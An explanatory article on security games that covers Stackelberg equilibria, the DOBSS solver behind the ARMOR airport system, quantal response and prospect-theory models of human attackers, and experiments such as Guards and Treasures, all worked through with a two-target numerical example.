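# Quantal response and other bounded-rationality models of attackers in security games

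## Security games and the perfectly rational attacker

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who is looking for the weak spot. Airport police with a few bomb-sniffing dogs face this problem, as do air marshals who can ride on only a fraction of a day's flights and rangers who patrol a wildlife reserve. The model belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its main use is to compute how often to guard each target, given estimates of what each is worth to both sides.

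Research on these games grew quickly from about 2006, much of it at the University of Southern California. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists systems in use at Los Angeles International Airport from 2007, in the US Federal Air Marshal Service from 2009, and on Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports. The early systems assumed that the attacker would study the defenses, calculate without error which target was best, and attack it. Much of the later research aims to model an attacker who behaves more like a person.

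### Players, targets and payoffs

The game has two players. The *defender* has a limited number of resources, such as guards, dogs or patrol boats, and assigns them to a set of *targets*. The *attacker* picks one target to attack. A *pure strategy* for the defender is a complete assignment of resources to targets. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over these assignments, from which the defender draws a new assignment each day.

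The number of possible assignments grows very fast. There are 56 ways to assign three guards to eight airport terminals, but about 17 trillion ways to assign ten guards to a hundred targets, a figure given in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (2009). Researchers therefore usually describe the defender's plan by its *coverage probabilities*, where xᵢ is the chance that a guard is at target i when the attack comes. If any guard can go anywhere, this shorthand loses nothing, and the probabilities add up to the number of guards. It can fail when guards are tied to routes, as air marshals are, because some combinations of probabilities then correspond to no possible schedule.

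Four numbers describe the stakes at each target. The attacker receives a reward Rᵢᵃ for hitting target i unguarded and a penalty Pᵢᵃ for hitting it guarded. The defender receives a reward Rᵢᵈ if the target was guarded and a penalty Pᵢᵈ if it was not. Together these numbers form the *payoff structure*. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write the two players' *expected utilities*, meaning their average payoffs weighted by probability, as

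Uᵢᵃ = xᵢPᵢᵃ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢᵃ  (attacker)

Uᵢᵈ = xᵢRᵢᵈ + (1 − xᵢ)Pᵢᵈ  (defender)

Each player's reward is larger than their penalty, so extra coverage at a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it is guarded. But one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. A terrorist caught by the police may still benefit from the publicity, and a smuggler may care little about a building whose destruction would be a catastrophe for the police.

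A *best response* is the choice with the highest expected utility given what the other player does. A *perfectly rational attacker* always plays a best response. "Rational" here means only that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities, weighs them correctly against the rewards and penalties, and never picks a target that is even slightly worse than the best. The attacker's aims need not be reasonable.

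### Why the defender commits first

Stackelberg games come from economics, where the standard example is a firm that sets its output before its rival does. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker picks a target after seeing it. Planned attacks tend to happen in this order. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) points out that anyone can watch an airport's checkpoints for a few weeks and learn the pattern.

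A defender can gain from letting the attacker see the plan if the plan is randomized. The attacker then learns the odds that each target is guarded but not where the guards will be that day, a distinction that Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, treats as essential. The defender can set those odds to steer the attacker toward a target where an attack does less harm. Revealing a fixed plan would bring no gain, since the attacker would go wherever the guards were not. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved in general that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets equilibrium payoffs at least as high as when both players move at once.

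The usual solution is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender's best plan against a perfectly rational attacker. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines it by three conditions. First, the attacker plays a best response to every plan the defender might choose. Second, when several targets are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. Third, given this behavior, no other plan would leave the defender better off. A small example shows why theorists include the second condition, even though it seems optimistic.

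### A game with two targets

In a simple example, a single guard protects two targets, covering A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x. The attacker gains 6 at A or 2 at B if the target is unguarded, and loses 2 at either if the guard is there. The defender loses 6 if the attacker hits A unguarded, 9 if the attacker hits B unguarded, and nothing if the guard is at the attacked target. So the attacker prefers A, although the defender has more to lose at B.

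The expected utilities follow from the formulas above:

- attacker at A: −2x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 8x
- attacker at B: −2(1 − x) + 2x = 4x − 2
- defender if the attack is at A: −6(1 − x)
- defender if the attack is at B: −9x

| Chance x that the guard is at A | Attacker's utility at A | Attacker's utility at B | Defender's utility, attack at A | Defender's utility, attack at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
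| 0.4 | 2.8 | −0.4 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −2 | −6 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −9 |

If the guard always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 9. If the guard always stands at B, the attacker goes to A and the defender loses 6. If the guard chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, the attacker goes to A and the defender loses only 3 on average.

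Conitzer describes a general method for finding the defender's best plan in a Stackelberg game. For each action the attacker might take, the defender finds the best plan among those that make that action a best response, and then chooses the plan with the highest utility. Attacking A is a best response when 6 − 8x is at least 4x − 2, which means x is at most 2/3. Within that range the defender wants to cover A as much as possible, so x = 2/3 and the defender's utility is −2. Attacking B is a best response when x is at least 2/3. There the defender wants x as low as possible, which is again 2/3, but the utility is −6. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore x = 2/3, with an attack on A and a utility of −2 for the defender.

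At x = 2/3 the attacker expects exactly 2/3 of a point from either target, so the defender's utility of −2 depends on the indifferent attacker choosing A. If the attacker chose B, the defender's loss would triple. The standard defense of the tie rule is that the defender can break the tie herself by lowering x slightly. At x = 0.65 the attacker expects 0.8 at A and 0.6 at B, so a perfectly rational attacker chooses A, and the defender's utility is −2.1. She can get arbitrarily close to −2 by raising x toward 2/3. If ties went to B, she would have no best plan, because she could always do slightly better by moving x closer to 2/3. This is the main reason theorists prefer the strong form of the equilibrium.

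Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that such ties recur throughout security games, because an algorithm that assigns coverage without wasting guards keeps shifting it until several targets look equally good to the attacker. They also show that a small adjustment may not break the tie when guards are bound to schedules. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that if the payoffs of a Stackelberg game are drawn at random, then with probability one, an optimal plan that randomizes depends on a tie that could hurt the leader.

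Some attackers do not watch the guard, either because undercover officers are hard to observe or because watching is too much trouble. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that in a large class of security games, including those in which any guard can cover any single target, the defender can use her Stackelberg plan whether or not the attacker observes it, because it is also an equilibrium plan when both sides move at once. In the two-target game, the guard still covers A two times in three when both sides move at once, but the attacker now hits A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the defender's expected utility falls to −3.6. Commitment helps her in this game only because the attacker, who is indifferent between the targets in both cases, chooses differently.

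### ARMOR and DOBSS

The first well-known system to apply this theory was ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). It began scheduling vehicle checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007 and dog patrols in the terminals in November 2007. The airport police had asked for randomization. They had previously alternated checkpoints, a pattern an observer could learn, and people are poor at producing random sequences by hand.

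Inside ARMOR ran an algorithm called DOBSS, the Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, which Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, had introduced. It computes the defender's best plan against perfectly rational attackers, and the assumption sits in one line of the program. For each action j that the attacker could take, let Vⱼ be its expected utility to the attacker under the defender's plan, let a be the highest utility the attacker can reach, and let qⱼ be a switch set to 1 for the action the attacker takes and 0 for the others. DOBSS requires, for every j,

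0 ≤ a − Vⱼ ≤ (1 − qⱼ)M

where M is some very large number. The left half makes a at least as large as the utility of every action. The right half has no effect on actions whose switch is off, because M is so large, but for the action whose switch is on it forces Vⱼ to equal a. The attacker can thus take only an action that is a best response. The solver then looks for the plan and the switches that together give the defender the highest expected utility, and since it sets the switches too, it settles every tie in her favor.

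The word "Bayesian" in the name refers to uncertainty about who the attacker is. The police might face a well-financed terrorist, a drug smuggler or a petty criminal, each with different payoffs. DOBSS gives each type its own switches and weights each type by its probability. Earlier methods first merged all the types into one attacker with a separate action for every combination of the types' choices, and the problem soon became too large. Pita and colleagues report tests on a small patrolling game with three houses. Two rival methods found no solution within 30 minutes once there were eight or more types, whereas DOBSS handled up to 14 types in under ten seconds. Every type is still perfectly rational in this model, always choosing the action that is best given its own payoffs.

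Pita and colleagues also compared ARMOR's schedules with ones that treated every terminal alike. Three dog units placed by DOBSS did better than six placed uniformly. On one Friday, the police's expected reward was 1.37 with the three units and −1.47 with the six. These rewards were calculated within the model, which assumes that the attacker responds optimally. They show that weighting the targets helps considerably if attackers are perfectly rational, but not whether real attackers are. The police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people driving weapons into the airport, but a handful of arrests is not much evidence about how attackers choose their targets.

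The later schedulers for air marshals (IRIS) and for airport security across the United States (GUARDS) used the same assumption, which remains common. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) and *MLN-EIGS* (2026), on intercepting a fleeing attacker on a road network, both solve for a strong Stackelberg equilibrium against an attacker who plays a best response.

### Maximin, the cautious alternative

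A defender who trusts no theory of the attacker can use *maximin*, the plan with the best worst-case result. She needs only her own payoffs to find it. In the two-target game, her worst-case utility is the lower of −6(1 − x) and −9x. This is highest when the two are equal, at x = 0.4, where her utility is −3.6 whichever target the attacker chooses.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the maximin and Stackelberg plans coincide, because the attacker's best choice is also the worst one for the defender. In other games, maximin can leave the defender worse off against a perfectly rational attacker. Here, he attacks A and she loses 3.6, whereas she would lose 2 under the equilibrium plan. But no attacker can make her lose more than 3.6 on average under maximin, while she can lose 6 under the equilibrium plan. Yang and colleagues used both plans as baselines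 in their experiments with people, with DOBSS representing perfect rationality and maximin representing robustness.

### How the assumption can fail a defender

Yang and colleagues call perfect rationality a reasonable starting point for the first generation of systems, but they make two complaints about it. The first is that it ignores attacker errors that hurt the defender. Suppose the defender has broken the tie as theory advises and plays x = 0.65. An attacker who slightly misjudges the odds and hits B gives up only 0.2 of a point, so one would expect real people to make this error often. When they do, the defender's utility drops from −2.1 to −5.85. DOBSS gives this outcome no weight because its model rules it out. A model of noisy choice such as quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but every option sometimes, does give it weight.

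Their other complaint is that a defender who assumes perfect rationality cannot exploit predictable errors. Suppose attackers are so drawn by the prize of 6 that they keep going to A until the guard is there four days in five. A defender who knew this could set x just below 0.8 and lose about 1.2 per attack, instead of the 2 she loses at equilibrium. But if she were wrong and the attacker were perfectly rational, he would go to B and she would lose about 7.2.

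## Quantal response: a model of noisy choice, 1995–2008

To plan for an attacker who makes mistakes, a defender needs some idea of which mistakes are likely. People tend to err when two options are close in value, and they rarely pass over a large prize for a small one. Quantal response is a rule of choice that captures this pattern by making an error less likely the more the attacker would lose by it. A model in which he slips with a fixed probability and then picks a target at random would miss the pattern. "Quantal" means that the options are separate items, such as targets, rather than points on a continuous scale.

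### Origins in psychology and economics

The idea comes from experiments in which psychologists asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People were nearly always right when the difference was large and close to guessing when it was tiny. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that, in such choices, the chance of picking an option equals its intensity divided by the sum of all the intensities. If payoffs replace intensities, someone choosing between payoffs of 3 and 1 picks the larger 75% of the time.

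Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, note two drawbacks of this rule for games. It breaks down when payoffs are negative, as an attacker's penalties usually are. Its probabilities also change when the same amount is added to every payoff, although the choice is strategically the same. In the example, adding 10 to both payoffs cuts the 75% to 54%.

The economist Daniel McFadden, who shared the Nobel prize in 2000, developed a version without these drawbacks and applied it to practical questions such as how people travel to work. In a footnote to *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), he traces his approach to Luce's theory and to a problem about the selection of highway routes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists took choice itself to be random,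 whereas McFadden assumed that people pick what they like best and that their choices appear random because of what the analyst does not know.

Both interpretations make sense for an attacker, who may be careless or may have a motive unknown to the police, such as a grudge against one airline. A defender planning for a single attack can use the same probabilities either way. The difference matters over many attacks, because a grudge, unlike a careless mistake, carries over from one attack to the next.

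### The logit formula

Let Uᵢ be the attacker's expected utility from target i. The model assumes that he does not act on Uᵢ itself but on

Uᵢ + εᵢ/λ

where εᵢ is a random error and λ is a positive number that sets how much the errors matter. He attacks the target for which this sum is highest. The usual further assumption is that the errors are independent and all follow the *extreme value distribution*, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Analysts use this curve mainly because the algebra comes out neatly. Errors from the ordinary bell curve lead to the similar *probit* model, which has no such simple formula.

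The derivation takes three steps. Suppose the error at target i equals t. Then target i beats target j if εⱼ is below t + λ(Uᵢ − Uⱼ), which happens with probability exp(−e^(−t)·e^(λ(Uⱼ−Uᵢ))). Because the errors are independent, the chance that target i beats all its rivals is the product of these probabilities. The last step is to average that product over every value t might take. With s = e^(−t), the average is the integral of e^(−sD) from s = 0 to infinity, which equals 1/D, where D is the sum of e^(λ(Uⱼ−Uᵢ)) over all targets, including i. The chance of an attack on target i is therefore

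qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λUⱼ)

This is the *logit* formula, and λ is the *rationality parameter*. At λ = 0 every term equals 1, so the attacker picks each of n targets with probability 1/n, whatever they are worth. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of attacking the best target approaches 1, and quantal response becomes best response. For values in between, each extra point of utility multiplies a target's odds by e^λ.

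In the two-target game, when the guard chooses a target by flipping a fair coin, A is worth 2 points more to the attacker than B. An attacker with λ = 0.5 then chooses A 73% of the time, and one with λ = 5 almost always does. At x = 0.65, A is worth only 0.2 points more, and the figures fall to 52% and 73%. The attacker with λ = 5 therefore almost never makes a mistake that loses 2 points, but 27% of the time makes one that loses 0.2 points, which DOBSS assumed would never happen.

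A value of λ can be interpreted only if the units of the payoffs are known, because the same behavior gives a λ one hundred times larger when payoffs are in dollars than when they are in cents. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so the formula implies that people choose more accurately when the stakes rise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, doubt that this always holds, because a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. A variant of Luce's rule raises each payoff to a power, which makes choices depend on the ratios of payoffs instead of their differences. It has fit better in experiments where the stakes varied widely.

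### One noisy player or several

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended McFadden's model from travelers, who did not have to outguess anyone, to games in which several players choose at the same time. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player is noisy and knows exactly how noisy the others are. Each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to the other players' actual probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that, with logit errors, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which all players best respond to one another, as the errors shrink to zero. They then fitted the model to a range of experiments by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable.

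If both players in the two-target game move at once and both have λ = 0.5, then in equilibrium the guard chooses A with probability 0.57 and the attacker chooses A with probability 0.64. Each probability depends on both players' payoffs, because each player responds to the other. With perfectly rational players, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.6.

Quantal response equilibrium became popular because it explained results that Nash equilibrium could not. In a matching game, one player, the matcher, wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the prize for matching on heads rises from 2 to 10. In the Nash equilibrium, the matcher still picks heads half the time, because his probabilities only have to keep his opponent indifferent between heads and tails. In experiments, matchers pick heads more often than that, as quantal response equilibrium predicts.

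In *level-k* reasoning, mistakes come from wrong beliefs about other people rather than from noise in the choice itself. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. If nobody can see the guard in the two-target game, a level-1 attacker thinks the guard is equally likely to be at either target and goes to A. A level-2 attacker also goes to A, because he expects the guard to be at B, where the defender has more to lose. A level-3 attacker expects the defender to have anticipated an attack on A and guarded it, so he goes to B.

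Quantal response can be combined with level-k reasoning. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k, players think everyone else reasons less deeply than they do. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) showed that this model is a special case of a quantal response model whose players underestimate one another. According to Goeree and colleagues, one experimentalist said of quantal response equilibrium (QRE), "I like the QR but not the E." Many researchers likewise accept noisy choice but doubt that players hold correct beliefs, at least in a game they have never played before.

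In a Stackelberg security game, only the attacker's choice needs to be modeled as noisy. A computer produces the defender's plan, so her choice needs no error term, and the attacker has seen the plan, so he doesn't have to guess what she will do. The analyst replaces the attacker's best response with the logit formula and looks for the plan that maximizes the defender's average utility, Σᵢ qᵢUᵢᵈ. Models of beliefs, such as level-k, would matter only if the attacker could not observe the coverage.

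### The two-target game with a noisy attacker

In the two-target game, target A is worth 8 − 12x more to the attacker than target B, where x is again the chance that the guard is at A. He therefore attacks A with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(8 − 12x)))

and the defender's expected utility is −6(1 − x)q − 9x(1 − q). No neat formula gives the best x, but a computer can find it by trying values.

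| Attacker's λ | Defender's best x | Chance of an attack on A | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| 0.127 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −3.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.73 | −3.40 |
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.83 | −3.14 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.97 | −2.44 |
| 20 | 0.646 | 0.99 | −2.15 |
| toward infinity | toward 2/3 | toward 1 | toward −2 |

The best x rises steadily with λ, but the defender's utility first falls and then rises. Against a purely random attacker, she guards B all the time, because an hour of guarding prevents more loss there and nothing she does will change where he goes. Once he responds even slightly to her coverage, that plan makes him more likely to attack the unguarded A, so she has to spread her coverage. Her utility is lowest at λ of about 0.127, where her best plan is the maximin plan, x = 0.4. As λ grows further, her utility rises again because she can steer a more responsive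 attacker toward A, where she has less to lose. In a zero-sum game, a more accurate attacker would always be at least as bad for her.

The equilibrium plan from the previous section, x = 2/3, makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker, so a logit attacker splits his attacks evenly between them for every finite λ. The defender's utility is then −4, worse than the −3.6 she gets from maximin. Against an attacker with λ = 5, she should set x to 0.61, accepting a little more risk at A so that A remains clearly the better target for him.

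The choice of λ matters too, though less in the middle of the range than at the ends. If the defender plans for λ = 5 and the attacker's true λ is 0.5, she gets −3.65 instead of −3.40. If she plans for a random attacker and his true λ is 0.5, she leaves A unguarded and gets −5.89.

### Red buses and blue buses

Dividing one logit probability by another gives

qᵢ/qⱼ = e^(λ(Uᵢ − Uⱼ))

How often the attacker chooses target i relative to target j depends only on those two targets, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This property makes the model easy to use, but McFadden described it in 1976 as "sometimes undesirable."

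Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through the standard example, in which commuters choose between a car and a bus that take equally long. The formula gives each a share of one half. If the bus company then paints some of its buses red and the others blue, the formula has three equally good options and gives each one third. But the color of the buses should not affect how many people drive, so one would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the other half to split between red and blue buses.

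This problem arises because the model assumes that errors are independent. Whatever makes a commuter overrate the red bus will make him overrate the blue one too. A defender's list of targets can create the same problem. Suppose the police in the two-target game list the two entrances of A separately, with the same payoffs and the same guard covering both. At x = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the predicted share of attacks on A rises from 73% to 84%, although the airport itself has not changed. *Nested logit* models reduce the problem by grouping similar options and allowing their errors to be correlated, but the analyst then has to decide which targets are similar.

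### Can the equilibrium fit anything?

By the early 2000s, quantal response equilibrium had matched data from auctions, bargaining, coordination games and much else. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) asked how informative such a match is. They proved that if the analyst can freely choose the distribution of the errors, the equilibrium can exactly reproduce any pattern of behavior in any finite normal-form game, so long as every action has some chance of being played. This remains true if the errors must average zero and be either independent or identically distributed, but not if they must be both, as in the logit formula. Even a weaker condition, that swapping the errors between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged, rules out some behavior.

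Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2005 paper contains a simple version of the construction, in which a player chooses an option that pays 1 over an option that pays 2 90% of the time. The error on the better option is always 0. The error on the worse option is +2 nine times in ten and −18 one time in ten, which averages zero. Nine times in ten, the worse option therefore appears to pay 3, and the player chooses it.

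In the version with identical distributions, both errors are spread evenly over the same range, 20 units wide. The error on the worse option is always 2 units above the other, wrapping around to the bottom of the range when it passes the top, which keeps the two distributions identical. The errors then favor the worse option by 2 units nine times in ten.

Haile and colleagues extend this to a whole game by starting from the observed behavior. Everyone's choice probabilities determine each player's expected payoff from each action, so each player faces the same kind of problem as the person choosing between 1 and 2. For each player, the analyst chooses a distribution of errors that produces the observed probabilities. Every player is then making a quantal response to what the others actually do, which is the definition of the equilibrium. The argument also works with one player, so it covers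 an attacker who responds to a plan he has seen.

Haile and colleagues said they were criticizing only the habit of treating a good fit in a single game as evidence for the equilibrium, not the equilibrium itself. They acknowledged that every application they knew of assumed independent errors with identical distributions, usually in the logit form. But even the logit form can rule out very little. At x = 0.5 in the two-target game, every share of attacks on A from one half to nearly 100% fits some value of λ. An observer who saw attacks only under that plan could not reject the model unless the attacker chose B more than half the time.

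### Three ways to make the model testable

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* in reply to an early draft of the proof. They restricted the behavior rather than the errors. A *regular* quantal response gives every action some probability, changes smoothly as payoffs change, makes an action more likely when its payoff rises, and makes better actions more likely than worse ones. The rigged examples break the last condition. These requirements limit what the model can predict even without a particular formula. In a version of the matching game with a large prize for one outcome, only a sixth of all possible combinations of behavior satisfy them.

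The last condition is a stronger assumption than it looks. Goeree and colleagues point out that if people's errors about the worst of three options vary far more than their errors about the other two, they may choose the worst option more often than the middle one. An attacker who has scouted two targets thoroughly and a third hardly at all might behave this way, though Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that anyone does.

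Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, kept only the condition that choice probabilities have the same order as expected payoffs. They showed that the resulting set of predictions includes those of all quantal response models and shrinks factorially as the number of actions grows. For a lone attacker, there are K! ways to rank K targets by how often he attacks them, and only one matches the ranking by utility if no two targets tie. The condition therefore excludes half of all possible attack patterns with two targets, and all but one in 40,320 with eight. This answers the charge that the model can fit anything, provided the analyst knows the attacker's utilities, which experimenters set themselves but police have to estimate.

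A more demanding test is to fix the logit form, estimate λ once, and predict behavior in a new game. If 73% of attackers choose A when the guard is there half the time, λ is about 0.5, and the share should rise to 92% when the guard is there only a quarter of the time. A different result would count against the model. Haile and colleagues also recommended comparing related games, and they proposed a test that does not need the logit formula. If people act on utility plus error, and the errors do not change, then removing one option should never make another less popular.

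In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment that followed the fixed-λ approach. Pairs of people acted as firms and set prices between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sold one unit. The other had to match that price and sold only a fraction of a unit, either 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the version of the game. In both versions each firm gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60. The experimenters took λ from an earlier experiment with a different game and predicted average prices of 128 in the 0.8 version and 78 in the 0.2 version. The observed averages were 121 and about 69, so the same λ captured both the large departure from Nash equilibrium in the first version and the small one in the second.

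Other attempts to use a fixed error distribution were less successful. Haile and colleagues cite a formal test by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey themselves that rejected a fixed distribution, and a study by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which one distribution predicted behavior poorly across games. Most researchers had estimated a new λ for each version of their experiment, and several found that it changed as players gained experience. The price experiment drew its subjects from the same pool as the earlier one and paired them in the same way, but Goeree and colleagues see no general reason why a λ that works in one experiment should work in another with different people and pay.

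## Prospect theory and quantal response tested on people, 2010–2013

From 2010 to 2013, researchers at the University of Southern California tested whether quantal response describes attackers. They had people play the attacker against computer-generated defense plans and measured how well the defender did. They compared quantal response mainly with COBRA, an algorithm that leaves a margin for the attacker's errors, and prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of how people handle risk.

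### COBRA: leaving a margin for error

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, built COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption) by changing DOBSS in two places. The first change concerns what the attacker believes. People who know nothing about a set of events tend to treat them all as equally likely, and they move away from this starting point slowly as evidence comes in. Psychologists call this habit *anchoring*. If the guards have n possible assignments and one of them has true probability p, COBRA assumes that the attacker acts as if its probability were

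p′ = w/n + (1 − w)p

The weight w should be 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing and 0 for one who knows the plan exactly. Three guards spread evenly over eight doors would cover each door 37.5% of the time, so an attacker with w = 0.5 treats a door with 70% coverage as if it had about 54%. Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2022), in *Sequential Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, later built the same bias into games with several moves. In their tests with people, a defender who allowed for the bias did better than one who assumed perfect rationality.

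COBRA's second change is to assume that the attacker may pick any target whose expected utility to him is within a margin ε of the best one. It maximizes the defender's worst-case expected utility over those targets. In the two-target game, with ε = 2.5 and no anchoring, COBRA covers A with probability 0.46. At that coverage, A is worth 2.5 points more to the attacker than B, just enough to rule B out, and the defender's expected utility is −3.25. This lies between the −3.6 that maximin guarantees and the −2 that she gets from the Stackelberg plan if the attacker is perfectly rational. Pita and colleagues proved that COBRA becomes DOBSS when w and ε are both zero, and maximin when ε is large enough.

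In tests of COBRA, 218 people played 2,960 games in all. In each game, three pirates guarded eight doors, and the player tried to steal a treasure from behind one door. Some players saw none of the pirates' earlier positions, some saw their positions in 5 or 20 earlier rounds, and some learned the exact probability that a pirate would guard each door. The players in the main experiment were engineering students. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and found out after each game whether the pirates had caught them.

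COBRA did much better than DOBSS in some games. In one payoff structure, when players knew the exact probabilities, the defender averaged −2.19 with DOBSS and −0.33 with a version of COBRA. Only 12.5% of players chose the door that DOBSS predicted, or one at least as good for the defender. In another payoff structure, DOBSS beat every version of COBRA in the main experiment when players knew the probabilities. Pita and colleagues then tried a new value of w on 40 more people, and COBRA averaged −1.35 against −1.5 for DOBSS. They had chosen three of their four payoff structures because small errors by the attacker would hurt the defender badly, which is where a margin for error should help most.

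The anchoring part of the model received mixed support. Players who had seen nothing behaved as if w were 1. But in three of the four payoff structures, intermediate values of w also worked best against players who knew the exact probabilities, for whom w should have been 0. In practice, w was more a parameter to tune than a measure of what the players had seen. Pita and colleagues suggest this may be because people have trouble reasoning about a plan that spreads the guards very evenly.

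### Prospect theory

Prospect theory offers a more detailed account of the attacker's preferences. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect theory* after finding that people's choices between gambles broke the rules of expected utility in regular ways. For example, people give too little weight to probable outcomes compared with certain ones, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky called the *certainty effect*. The usual formulas and parameter values come from a later version of the theory, set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992).

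The theory replaces both parts of an expected utility, the payoffs and the probabilities. People judge a payoff as a gain or loss from a *reference point*, which in the security experiments is zero. The *value function* turns a payoff C into a subjective value:

V(C) = C^α for gains

V(C) = −θ(−C)^β for losses

With exponents below 1, each further point matters a little less than the one before. The multiplier θ represents *loss aversion*. The standard values are α = β = 0.88 and θ = 2.25, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

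The *weighting function* turns a probability x into the weight that a person gives it:

π(x) = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)^(1/γ)

Yang and colleagues took γ = 0.64 as the standard value. A 5% chance then gets a weight of 0.12 and a 95% chance a weight of 0.82, so people overweight rare events and underweight likely ones. Some later experiments with repeated attacks pointed to an S-shaped curve, which does the opposite. The weights of a gain and a loss need not add up to 1. Tversky and Kahneman allowed separate curves for gains and losses, but Yang and colleagues used one curve for both.

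The *prospect* of attacking target i is

π(xᵢ)V(Pᵢᵃ) + π(1 − xᵢ)V(Rᵢᵃ)

and the theory has the attacker choose the target where this is highest. Yang and colleagues' game includes a gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of −3 and a 59% chance of a guard. Its expected utility is 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8 = 1.51. For the prospect, the reward of 8 becomes 6.23 and the penalty of −3 becomes −5.92, while the probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41 become weights of 0.486 and 0.385. The result is

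0.486 × (−5.92) + 0.385 × 6.23 = −0.48

Under prospect theory, this gate is a bad bet, even though it is a good one on average. Loss aversion causes most of the change, since the prospect would be about 1.1 if θ were 1. A player who must open some gate may still choose this one if the others are worse. But compared with expected utility, prospect theory predicts more attacks on gates where the possible loss is small or unlikely.

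### Planning against each kind of attacker

Each model of the attacker needs an algorithm that finds the defender's best plan against him. BRPT (Best Response to Prospect Theory) is DOBSS with an attacker who maximizes prospects instead of expected utilities, still without making mistakes. It approximates the weighting curve with five straight segments that stay within 0.03 of the curve, because the exact curve would make the problem too hard for the solver.

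Robust Prospect Theory (RPT) uses a margin like COBRA's. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose prospect is within ε of the highest, and it maximizes the defender's worst result among those targets. Yang and colleagues set ε at 2.5, a quarter of the largest possible reward.

BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response) maximizes the defender's average utility against an attacker who follows the logit formula. A computer can try every plan when there are two targets, but there are far too many plans with eight, and the defender's utility has several separate peaks. BRQR therefore starts from a random plan and improves it step by step until no small change helps. It repeats this from 300 random starting points and keeps the best result. This usually works well but does not guarantee the best possible plan.

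Yang and colleagues also tried a variant of quantal response in which the least guarded target has a special attraction. They called it *quantal response with rank-related expected utility*, or QRRU. The chance of an attack on target i is proportional to

e^(λᵤUᵢ + λₛSᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 for the target with the lowest coverage and 0 for the rest. To find the best plan against such an attacker, the algorithm solves the problem eight times, each time requiring a different target to be the least guarded, and keeps the best of the eight plans.

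### Guards and Treasures

For the first comparison, reported in *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) had 40 people play against five kinds of plan in seven payoff structures. The 2013 paper extended this to hundreds of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

Participants played an online game usually called Guards and Treasures, modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Three guards protected eight gates. For each gate, the screen showed the reward, the penalty and the probability that it was guarded, and the player chose one gate to open.

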